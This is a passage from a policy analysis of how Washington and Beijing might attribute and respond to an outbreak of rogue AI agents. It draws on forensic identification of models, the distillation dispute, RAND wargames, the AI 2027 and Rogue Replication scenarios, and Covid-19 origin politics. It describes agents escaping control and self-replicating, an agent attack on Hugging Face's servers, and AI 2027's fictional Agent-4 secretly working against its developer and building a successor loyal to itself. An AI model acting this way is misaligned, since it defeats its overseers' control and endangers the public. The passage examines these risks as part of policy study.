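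Working out a model's country of origin should be easier than working out its exact version. For example, every official version of Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier method, Trace, that used the commands an agent typed to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions. That test covered only one scenario and seven models, each from a different family.

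None of these figures covers a model that an operator has fine-tuned for the attack. Retraining can change how a model writes, perhaps enough to hide its identity. Identification can fail even when the model itself is unchanged. In *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a classifier could identify a web-browsing agent's model from its actions on a page, but changing only the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, was enough to break the classifier. Identification from the writing in the honeypots was more reliable, and accuracy fell by at most four percentage points when the classifier had not seen the harness before. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines the timing of an agent's traffic with traces from its network connection and browser. This method distinguishes whole agent systems, so it may reveal more about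 the software than about the model.

Distillation could lead investigators to the wrong country. A student model learns from its teacher's answers, so a classifier might mistake the student for the teacher because their styles are similar. An outbreak would leave far more writing to analyse than one honeypot attack, but the extra writing would only make investigators more confident in this mistake, not correct it.

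An agent's claim about its identity is even less reliable. On one honeypot, 13 of the 15 models called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, although none was. The researchers suggest that the name is common in training data or that some of the models had learned from Claude. Training data alone could probably explain much of this, because American models also gave the names of other models. xAI's Grok 4.6 began one attack by calling itself GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 5 named models from OpenAI and Google before giving its own name. In another attack, Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Officials who saw only the record of that attack could wrongly announce that an American model was responsible.

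### The distillation dispute

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic told American lawmakers that these three had generated more than 16 million interactions with Claude, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

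The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios wrote to federal agencies that actors based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He wrote that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked the models into revealing proprietary information. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences.

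On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The advisory alleged that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports. With that wording, the agencies did not accuse Beijing of ordering the extraction.

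China replied twice the next day. Its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said instead that Chinese AI was the result of technological self-reliance. The two replies are compatible only if distillation contributed little to Chinese models.

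Chinese state media had already made a broader counter-charge. In August, the China Daily commentary *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) argued that Washington called Chinese models dangerous while leaving American companies free to use, fine-tune and distil them. American companies do build on Chinese models, but the commentary gave no example of an American company distilling one. Using published weights also differs from the conduct Kratsios described, which was collecting a closed model's answers through disguised accounts.

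There is good evidence, independent of claims by American competitors, that distillation is common in China. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese companies and universities, with official encouragement, had used OpenAI's models and other American tools to make training data for Qwen and other systems (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

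It is less clear how much of the strongest Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. A count of 16 million interactions does not measure how much any model improved as a result. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and that it is not illegal.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials made no concrete commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to such theft.

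### Whose model would it be?

If rogue agents spread on a Chinese model, the dispute would give each government a way to blame the other. If investigators recovered the weights and matched them to one of Moonshot's models, Washington would call the model Chinese. Beijing could reply that, by Washington's own account, Moonshot had taken the model's abilities from Claude. That would be awkward after Chinese officials had called the accusation groundless, but they could make the point without accepting it by asking whether American officials still believed the September advisory.

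Washington could respond by claiming credit for the model's skill as American while blaming China for the outbreak, because Moonshot had copied the skill without the safeguards. In his April memo, Kratsios also argued that distillation could remove a model's guardrails. He was writing about guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", but officials could easily extend the argument to guardrails against hacking.

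The positions would reverse if the agents ran on a product like the coding model that the American company Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Beijing could call it an American product because an American company had trained it last and sold it, while Washington could point out that it was built on a Chinese model's weights. China Daily's complaint about American companies profiting from models that their government calls dangerous would fit this case well.

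Washington would have the better argument in the first case, because Moonshot would have decided how to train its model and whether to publish the weights, even if much of the training material came from Claude. Beijing would have the better argument in the second, because Anysphere would have had the last chance to test its version before selling it. But these are judgements about responsibility, so the two governments could still blame each other even if better forensic work led them to agree on every technical fact.

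If distillation transfers as much ability as Washington claims, a dangerous skill in an American frontier model could turn up in a Chinese open-weight model that neither country can recall. That would give both governments a reason to limit such skills in frontier models before anyone copied them. So far Washington has mostly treated distillation as theft and has proposed sanctions and better defences against copying. Those measures might keep the skill from spreading, but they would not slow development of the American model that had it first.

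## Crisis exercises and scenarios in which the culprit changes

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began running an exercise in which officials had to respond to a deadly cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The exercise comes closer to an outbreak than any real incident so far, because the attackers turn out to be AI agents spreading around the world with nobody controlling them.

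### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, with different people each time. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while the third group had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

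In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies, and there are reports of similar attacks in other countries. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

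All four groups discussed who was most likely responsible for the first attack. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war. They would want an assertive response that also prevented China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought Washington would have to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

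The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue agent. A wrong guess about the culprit in the first few days would therefore be hard to reverse.

Players also said that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards stronger responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In the exercise, they get the answer after a week, about as fast as in the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI had logs and confessed. Washington took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. After 26 deaths, a government would find it very hard to wait that long before acting on a suspicion.

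Players looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take no matter who was responsible. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications. They would also isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

The United States could start on all of these without China's help, but players doubted that it was ready. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They were also unsure whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown of large numbers of connected machines. Many of the robots might be imports, in which case the government would need help from foreign companies. Some of those companies would probably be Chinese, so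 Washington might have to ask for their help while still deciding whether to blame Beijing.

All four groups said it would help to have a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before such a crisis. The two governments announced an incident channel in September 2026, almost a year after RAND published these results. One group added that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary lines would be unreliable. A channel to Beijing would be useful in that situation only if it ran on equipment both sides still trusted.

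The players also wanted ways to attack the rogue agents, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Beijing could easily take such a strike on a data centre in China for an act of war, so this option too would depend on good communication.

### Cooperation without limits on AI

The players wanted to work with China to contain the agents, which partly supports the prediction about shared exposure. But Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players thought the government should have, and none of them would limit the training or release of AI models.

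One of the plans could lead to faster AI development. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan to develop and deploy these rapidly. A government that followed all of this advice would cooperate with China on network security while speeding up its own work on AI. Beijing might well see the faster AI work as racing, even if Washington meant it as defence.

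The players had only two hours of emergency planning, which left little opportunity to design a treaty. They may have thought limits on AI were desirable but too slow to help. Still, RAND asked them in the first turn how to prevent future attacks, and the answers it recorded were mostly about resilience and response.

### Whose model the agents ran on

Smith and colleagues never say whose model the rogue agents ran on. In the second turn of the exercise, players learn that the agents are uncontrolled and that their motives are unknown. Players wanted a way to determine "the origin or owner of the AI agents" and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

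RAND lists finding the origin and finding the owner as a single capability, but if a model's weights are open, investigators could easily find the origin without finding the owner.

The exercise therefore compares culprits, not origins. When players talked about an attack from China, they meant one for which China was responsible. They did not have to decide what to do about uncontrolled agents running on a Chinese model. The results do not show whether they would have treated such agents as a rogue AI and asked Beijing for help, or treated them as a Chinese attack or as negligence so serious that cooperation was politically impossible.

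RAND also never told any group that China was responsible. Players described what they would do in that case, but the only culprit they had to plan against was the rogue AI. People may talk more boldly about war with China when they don't have to decide whether to start one. They may also underestimate how angry they would be if China were responsible.

### Cyber Surprise

In another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, the AI system comes from China. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. Here too, the participants played the Principals Committee.

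The crisis begins when American intelligence discovers that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse code, write it and repair its weaknesses. China starts fixing the flaws in its networks at unprecedented speed, and American spies lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan also suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. An AI system beyond its operators' control could have carried out the attacks, or a third party could be taking advantage of the confusion.

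Players were very willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use the remaining American access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought justified risking retaliation.

Acquiring LING MAO could help American developers move faster, which would be racing in the strict sense. Sabotage would slow China without improving American AI. But it would give China a reason to hurry, and a Chinese developer that expected sabotage would be unlikely to stop for safety tests.

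The players made these decisions without reliable information about what LING MAO could do. They did not even know how far comparable American models had progressed, yet they were ready to take serious risks over any gap with LING MAO.

RAND later included Cyber Surprise in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, a review of 26 games, so an accident is a real possibility in the scenario. The players still favoured aggressive measures. This is the best evidence from the exercises that a Chinese origin could lead Washington to treat a possible loss of control as a contest. However, Cyber Surprise differs from Robot Insurgency in almost every important respect.

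| | Robot Insurgency | Cyber Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the AI system | Not stated | China |
| Culprit | Unknown at first, then uncontrolled AI agents | Never settled |
| Opening event | 26 deaths in Los Angeles | The United States loses access to Chinese networks |
| Known victims | Countries around the world | American industries and Taiwan |
| Sign of a Chinese lead | None reported | LING MAO's abilities |
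| Response to China | Cooperation, if a rogue AI is responsible | Sabotaging the system, acquiring it, or using remaining access to Chinese networks |

China's apparent lead probably explains the aggressive response better than the accident does. The players said they feared that America would fall permanently behind, and LING MAO had given them reason to fear this before the first attack. If the same attacks had come from an inferior Chinese model that escaped from a laboratory, the United States would have gained much less by sabotaging it.

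RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study when one country might attack the other's AI programme. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the attacker might want to secure its own lead or stop the other country from reaching human-level AI first.

### When China is the attacker from the start

In other exercises, the designers decide in advance who is to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China stirs up American anger about job losses and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the culprit in time to respond. RAND's recommendations include preparing asymmetric responses and coordinating export controls with allies, but not cooperating with China, which would make little sense if China were deliberately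 attacking.

Members of Congress took part in a similar exercise in July 2026. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an AI agent played China and attacked American railways, ports and utilities, so that members could consider what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. *Red Kraken*, an account of the exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the agent first targeted private contractors that the military depends on, and later the data that logistics software uses to schedule and route cargo.

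After the exercise Michael McCaul, the Republican congressman who led the members' participation, called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and said that China was no longer months behind. His claim about China was hard to reconcile with the British and American tests published the same month, in which Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin. McCaul may have held these views before the exercise, but his statement shows how easily a politician can take a simulated Chinese attack as a reason to race.

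### How to test the effect of origin

The players in Robot Insurgency were not typical of the people who would handle a real crisis. RAND started with officials whose work involved AI policy, then added people from national security agencies and others who had shown an interest in AI. These players were probably more willing than most officials to believe that an AI agent had acted on its own. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise did not test whether Beijing would agree to cooperate.

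All four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital against the rogue agents. Even if RAND had chosen the groups at random, this result would be compatible with as few as 40% of similar groups holding that view (the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval). RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. It fairly describes the report as an initial view of what policymakers might face.

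The main problem is that there was no control condition. To test the effect of origin, RAND would have to give different groups the same second turn and change one sentence in it. Some groups would learn that the agents ran on a closed American model, others on an open-weight American model, and others on a Chinese model. The deaths, the speed of the outbreak and the evidence about intent would stay the same.

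This would take many more sessions. Suppose 80% of groups would seek cooperation with China if the model was American, and 50% if it was Chinese. RAND would need about 40 groups for each version of the scenario to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three origins would take about 120 groups, or 1,500 people at the average size of RAND's groups. Detecting a smaller difference would take more groups.

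Some researchers already use wargames in this way. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes games designed as experiments to produce large sets of data on human decisions. The researchers used one called Signal to study how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and developed another, Tantalus, to study deterrence in cyberspace. It would be hard to recruit enough senior officials for such experiments. An experiment with students or junior analysts could measure the effect of the model's origin more precisely but might not predict what a cabinet would do.

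### AI 2027

Written scenarios can explore cases that exercises leave out, but they are arguments rather than evidence, because the author decides how everyone reacts. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If an ending depends on five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 17%. Readers can still learn from a scenario by asking which assumption produces its ending.

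*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, appeared in April 2025 and has two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds evidence that its most advanced model, Agent-4, is working against it, and a whistleblower tells the press. The leading Chinese developer is only about two months behind, partly because China has stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

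In the race ending, the committee fears losing the lead, so it keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The successor wins the government's trust, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models that people can monitor more easily. The government also gives OpenBrain other American companies' computing power, which helps it stay ahead while it makes these changes.

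The dangerous model is American and closed in both endings, so the committee's decision, not the model's origin, explains why they differ. The committee has a real choice because Agent-4 is still on OpenBrain's computers when members vote. If copies were already spreading across the internet, restricting the original would be too late.

The slowdown ending also assumes that Washington can build a large enough lead to feel safe. Amodei later made a similar argument, but Qian's interviews in Washington suggest that officials might never consider the lead large enough. If so, a real committee would be more likely to choose the race, even with the extra computing power.

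The United States and China make a deal in both endings. In the race ending, however, the AI systems on each side arrange the deal for their own purposes, and the people who welcome it have no reliable way to discover this. Joint limits are therefore a good sign only if people can check what they are agreeing to.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, another 2025 story, is an alternative to *AI 2027*. Its outbreak begins with open-weight models, then rogue agents spread and cyberwarfare between states follows.

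The outbreak depends on open-weight models learning to copy themselves across the internet before defenders are ready. The tests by Air and colleagues give this some support, but they used targets that were too easy to establish whether an outbreak could sustain itself.

The cyberwarfare depends on a separate assumption, that a state either mistakes rogue agents for an enemy attack or uses the confusion to launch its own attacks. The players in Robot Insurgency took both possibilities seriously. They said they would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war, and they asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. But they also wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Cyberwarfare is therefore most plausible if attribution is slow or if one government refuses to believe it.

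The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is therefore a warning about attribution as much as about open weights. Without a developer's logs, each government would have to rely on its own investigators, and the other government would have little reason to trust them.

### Stories that end in restraint

A 2025 report on how governments could verify limits on AI includes a story with the opposite outcome, in which an attack by a rogue AI leads to agreed limits. The story more or less had to end in an agreement, because otherwise there would be nothing to verify. It is therefore weak evidence that governments would react this way, but it can show what they would need if they did.

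An attack would lead to limits only if each government believed that the other had not launched it, expected that the next attack could hurt its own people, and had some way to check that the other was keeping its promises. Robot Insurgency meets the first two conditions by telling players that uncontrolled agents are spreading everywhere, but its players still asked for containment and better defences instead of limits. Whether governments can check on each other could determine whether they accept limits, since a government that cannot detect cheating has good reason to keep developing AI in case its rival does.

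RAND has also written eight scenarios about how human-level AI could affect geopolitics. In one, "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development, according to a RAND newsletter. Calling the event a malfunction makes a halt easier to imagine, because it implies that no enemy caused it. If a rogue AI were based on a Chinese model, Beijing might see a malfunction while Washington saw negligence or an attack.

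The model's country of origin matters more in some of these stories than in others. If Agent-4 belonged to a Chinese company, an American committee could not vote to restrict it. Washington would have to persuade Beijing to do so, or resort to the kind of sabotage that players favoured in Cyber Surprise. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, agents would spread in much the same way, since nobody can recall open weights from either country, but the governments might blame each other sooner. In the verification report's story, an American model would probably give Washington the easiest path to limits, because Washington could start by restricting its own companies. If the model were Chinese, Washington would first have to accept that Beijing had lost control of it, or had published it, without meaning to attack.

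## Covid-19: a disputed origin between the same two governments

The United States and China have argued for six years over whether one of them accidentally caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose Institute of Virology studies bat coronaviruses. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus passed to people from an infected animal or escaped during research.

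Covid-19 is the closest precedent for an outbreak of rogue agents running on a Chinese model. The virus copied itself, no government could recall it, and both countries suffered. More than 1.2 million people died in the United States alone, according to Mahoning Matters. Much of the evidence about how the pandemic began was in China, out of reach of American investigators.

The comparison with Covid-19 is weak on racing because both governments want better AI models, while neither wanted a better coronavirus. Blaming the other for the pandemic therefore gave neither government a reason to build one faster. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful) in China, and ordered a pause on such federally funded work at home until new rules were ready. This restraint carried little political risk because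 few Americans feared losing a race to make viruses more dangerous.

A dispute over rogue agents would also be narrower than the one over Covid-19. Chinese officials still dispute that the virus came from China at all, whereas investigators could probably match the agents' recovered weights to a published Chinese model within days. The long argument would be about how the agents got loose and who was responsible.

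### How the dispute ran

For the first two months of 2020, neither government made much of the virus's origin. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, suggested a link to the Wuhan laboratory in January, but few scientists pursued the idea, and Chinese officials accepted that the outbreak had started in Wuhan. In March, as the epidemic slowed in China and grew in the United States, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". By May his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, was claiming there was "enormous evidence" that it came from the laboratory. Both governments faced criticism at home for their handling of the disease, so each had a reason to talk about the other's conduct.

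American intelligence agencies had not reached that conclusion. President Biden ordered them to review the question in May 2021, a year after Pompeo's claim. Dawn reported that the agencies considered both an animal source and a laboratory leak plausible, rejected the idea that the virus was a bioweapon, and warned that they might never know its origin.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile negotiated a visit to Wuhan, but the terms made it a joint study with Chinese scientists rather than an independent investigation. The team arrived in January 2021, a year after the outbreak. It asked for the raw records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. The team reported that a laboratory leak was extremely unlikely, and Chinese officials have cited that finding ever since. American officials objected that the team had depended on data chosen by the Chinese government. In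 July 2021 China refused a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied the information it requested.

Some American agencies changed their positions. Fortune (2023) reported that the Energy Department moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory leak in February 2023, but Griffin (2023) found in June that this was still a minority view among the agencies. The CIA also came to favour a leak in January 2025. CBS News reported that the CIA had no new evidence and had reanalysed existing intelligence about the virus and China's laboratories. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memo from that month that sets out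 the agencies' positions. Low confidence, the most common rating, suggests that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

| Agency | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory or research incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory or research incident | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory or research incident | Low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Infected animal | Low when they published it in 2021 |

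Politicians acted without firmer evidence. Cotton, by then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the CIA's low-confidence judgement by calling on Washington to "make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 the Trump administration published a web page, *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025), that presented the laboratory as the virus's true origin. Later that month Beijing published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have emerged in the United States.

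In 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that the Wuhan research was "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" (ODNI, *Press Releases 2026*). By then much of the blame had shifted to the United States itself, because American grants had paid for some of that research. On 18 June, her last day in office, Director Tulsi Gabbard released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, the former head of the institute that made the grants, had lied to Congress (The Washington Times, 2026). Fauci has denied lying. One of the newly declassified documents, a 2020 assessment, found that the Wuhan laboratory had the capabilities and research activities a leak would have required, but its analysts did not conclude that one had happened (U.S. Right to Know, *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*).

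The fight over records was still going on in late November. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported that a retired officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed the government's claim that it could release no more.

The White House was more certain in public than its own agencies were, and only China could supply much of the missing evidence. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory theory, quotes an October 2023 memo in which intelligence officials said it would count heavily if a Chinese laboratory were found to have held the virus or a close relative. A rogue AI that escaped from a Chinese company could leave Washington in the same position, with the decisive logs in China. As with the argument over American grants, officials could also blame American companies, such as Nvidia for selling the chips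 or Anthropic for failing to prevent distillation.

### What happened to cooperation

Dealings with the WHO suffered most visibly. Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave, accusing the organisation of siding with China. Biden reversed the decision, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. In May 2025 the remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. The virus had done enormous harm to both the United States and China, yet they agreed to no joint limits on risky virus research.

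Direct exchanges between the two countries also shrank. In early 2020 Beijing did not accept repeated American offers to send experts. In July 2023 Washington suspended federal funding to the Wuhan institute, saying the institute had failed to hand over documents about its safety practices. The suspension removed a source of American leverage, because the institute had less reason to answer questions from a government that no longer funded it.

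Unlike their governments, American and Chinese scientists collaborated more on coronavirus research in the earliest days of the pandemic. But *One-Year In* (2022) found that international collaboration on coronavirus papers was less frequent over 2020 as a whole than before the pandemic.

Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, counted papers in all fields. Papers with authors in both the United States and China fell from 2.71% of the world's total in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a drop of about an eighth. The share of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell from 12% in 2016 to 8% in 2021. Collaboration between China and Europe kept growing despite lockdowns and travel bans in both places, so Wagner and Cai blame political tension more than the pandemic.

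The decline began in 2019, before anyone had heard of Covid-19, so the argument over the virus can't explain all of it. Washington was then investigating Chinese theft of technology and prosecuting researchers with Chinese ties. Microbiology was among the fields with the largest falls after 2018, but so were physics and materials science, which are closely tied to technological rivalry and unrelated to the pandemic's origin. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, also describe decades of convergence followed by a recent divergence. The origin dispute probably made an existing break worse. The figures end in 2021, too early to reflect projects that scientists never started because of the dispute.

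### What blame did to public opinion

In a mid-2020 survey of 1,003 US adults, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 78% placed a great deal or a fair amount of blame for the global spread of Covid-19 on Beijing's initial handling of the outbreak. Unfavourable views of China had risen 26 percentage points since 2018, to 73%, but only 7 of those points had come since March, so much of the rise came before the pandemic.

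The Week's *Most Americans still favor working with China to combat coronavirus* describes a poll in which 58% of Americans wanted Washington to set blame aside and work with Beijing against the virus, while 30% preferred to hold China accountable even if that meant cutting ties. When YouGov asked about punishment without mentioning cooperation, 40% wanted to punish China and 30% did not. Answers depend on how the question is worded, and politicians can choose which question the public hears.

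Experiments can separate the effect of an origin story from the opinions people already hold. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020), in *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, randomly assigned 1,071 Americans to read an article blaming a Chinese laboratory, one describing a natural origin, one presenting both theories, or nothing. The laboratory article raised belief in a laboratory origin by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the natural-origin article lowered it by 0.33. Each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin was associated with 0.63 points more support for making China pay or letting others sue it.

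That last figure is a correlation, and people who already disliked China may have been more likely both to believe in a leak and to want compensation. Combining the estimates, reading the laboratory article raised support for penalties by only about a quarter of a point compared with reading nothing, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The article also discussed both an accident and biological weapons, so the result does not show how people respond to an accident alone.

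*Narratives and opinion polarization* (Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from May 2020 in which Americans read a story, based on Fox News and CNN reports, that attributed Covid-19 to a laboratory accident. The story raised the probability that readers gave to an accident from 21% to 33%. It did not change their average view of foreign trade, but it widened the gap on trade between people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population.

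Neither experiment measured views on working with China to stop the virus, which would matter most in an AI outbreak. Both also tested the effect of only one short reading, whereas a president can repeat an accusation for years. The experiments suggest that a story about origin easily changes beliefs about the cause, and that its effect on policy depends on people's existing political views.

Chinese views of the United States also fell sharply between late 2019 and the end of 2022. Thomas, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe the pandemic's effect on opinion in 12 wealthy countries as a loss for both powers. In a survey of Chinese people living abroad, *COVID-19 and the Wuhan Diary* found that 93% agreed that no country should be blamed for a pandemic's origin, though their opinions may differ from those of people in China.

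### SARS and the duty to report

SARS, a related coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. Chinese officials concealed it for months, and some American media coverage stigmatised Chinese people, but Washington did not campaign against Beijing over the concealment. The two governments cooperated increasingly on public health for more than a decade afterwards, although scientists, most of them Chinese, did not convincingly trace the virus to bats until 2017. But SARS was much easier to forgive, because it killed 774 people worldwide and none in the United States, and Washington still hoped at the time to draw China into international institutions.

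SARS also gave new urgency to a stalled revision of the world's rules on disease. In 2005 WHO members adopted the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. A government must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning about it. It must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if at least two of these conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The duty applies "irrespective of origin or source", so it covers laboratory accidents and deliberate releases as well as infections from animals.

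The reporting system under the International Health Regulations worked only in part during the Covid-19 outbreak. The WHO learned of the cluster of cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan government website. The Regulations allow it to follow up unofficial reports, and it asked Beijing for details the next day. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours allowed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

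A legal duty to report regardless of fault had not removed the fear of blame. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues, and local officials had reason to fear their superiors. Governments also fear how other countries will respond. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. The Regulations include no penalty for silence that could outweigh the harm from such restrictions.

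Even so, the release of the genome shows what early reporting can achieve. Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days after the sequence was published. Its scientists needed to know the virus's genetic makeup, and that information would have been equally useful whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

### Warning before fault is settled

A similar rule for AI would require each government to report signs of an outbreak before anyone had established whose model was involved or who had started it. Agents copying themselves onto machines in another country would easily meet the tests of being unusual and able to spread. The report could list the flaw the agents exploit, the addresses they contact and the checksums of any recovered weights. Defenders can use this information without knowing who is at fault. Hugging Face gave such a warning in July 2026, when it disclosed the attack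 on its servers five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The health timetable would be far too slow for a rogue AI. It allows up to three days between learning of an event and reporting it, about as long as the main attack on Hugging Face lasted. An AI rule would need to set a deadline of hours and let officials send a first report while they were still unsure. This would cause more false alarms, which is tolerable if a report triggers only technical checks and not sanctions.

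Governments also cannot report what companies have not told them. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so even if Washington had had a duty to report, it would have had no information from OpenAI about their role before then. Each country would first have to require its developers, cloud providers and major victims to report to it.

Governments would have a stronger incentive to stay silent about an escaped model than about a disease outbreak. If Beijing reported that agents running on Qwen had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, American officials would have their strongest argument yet for banning Chinese models. Anthropic could lose foreign customers if Washington reported an escape involving Claude. The governments could promise not to use a report as grounds for sanctions for, say, 30 days, but that promise would not bind Congress or investors. A confidential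 report, perhaps through the incident channel announced in September 2026, would make it less risky to speak early, but it would not protect a government for long if victims abroad were already finding the same weights on their machines.

This last fact also gives governments a reason to report. An outbreak of an open-weight model that reached both countries would leave evidence in both, so hiding it would gain little time and make the eventual blame worse. The duty to report would be most useful when the model was closed or the agents had not yet left their country of origin, because only the developer or its government would then have the records. Those cases are also the easiest to conceal, especially if the agents belonged to a military or intelligence service. Neither government is likely to report its own covert operation within hours, even if it has agreed to.

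## The Australian breach and the US–China incident channel, 2026

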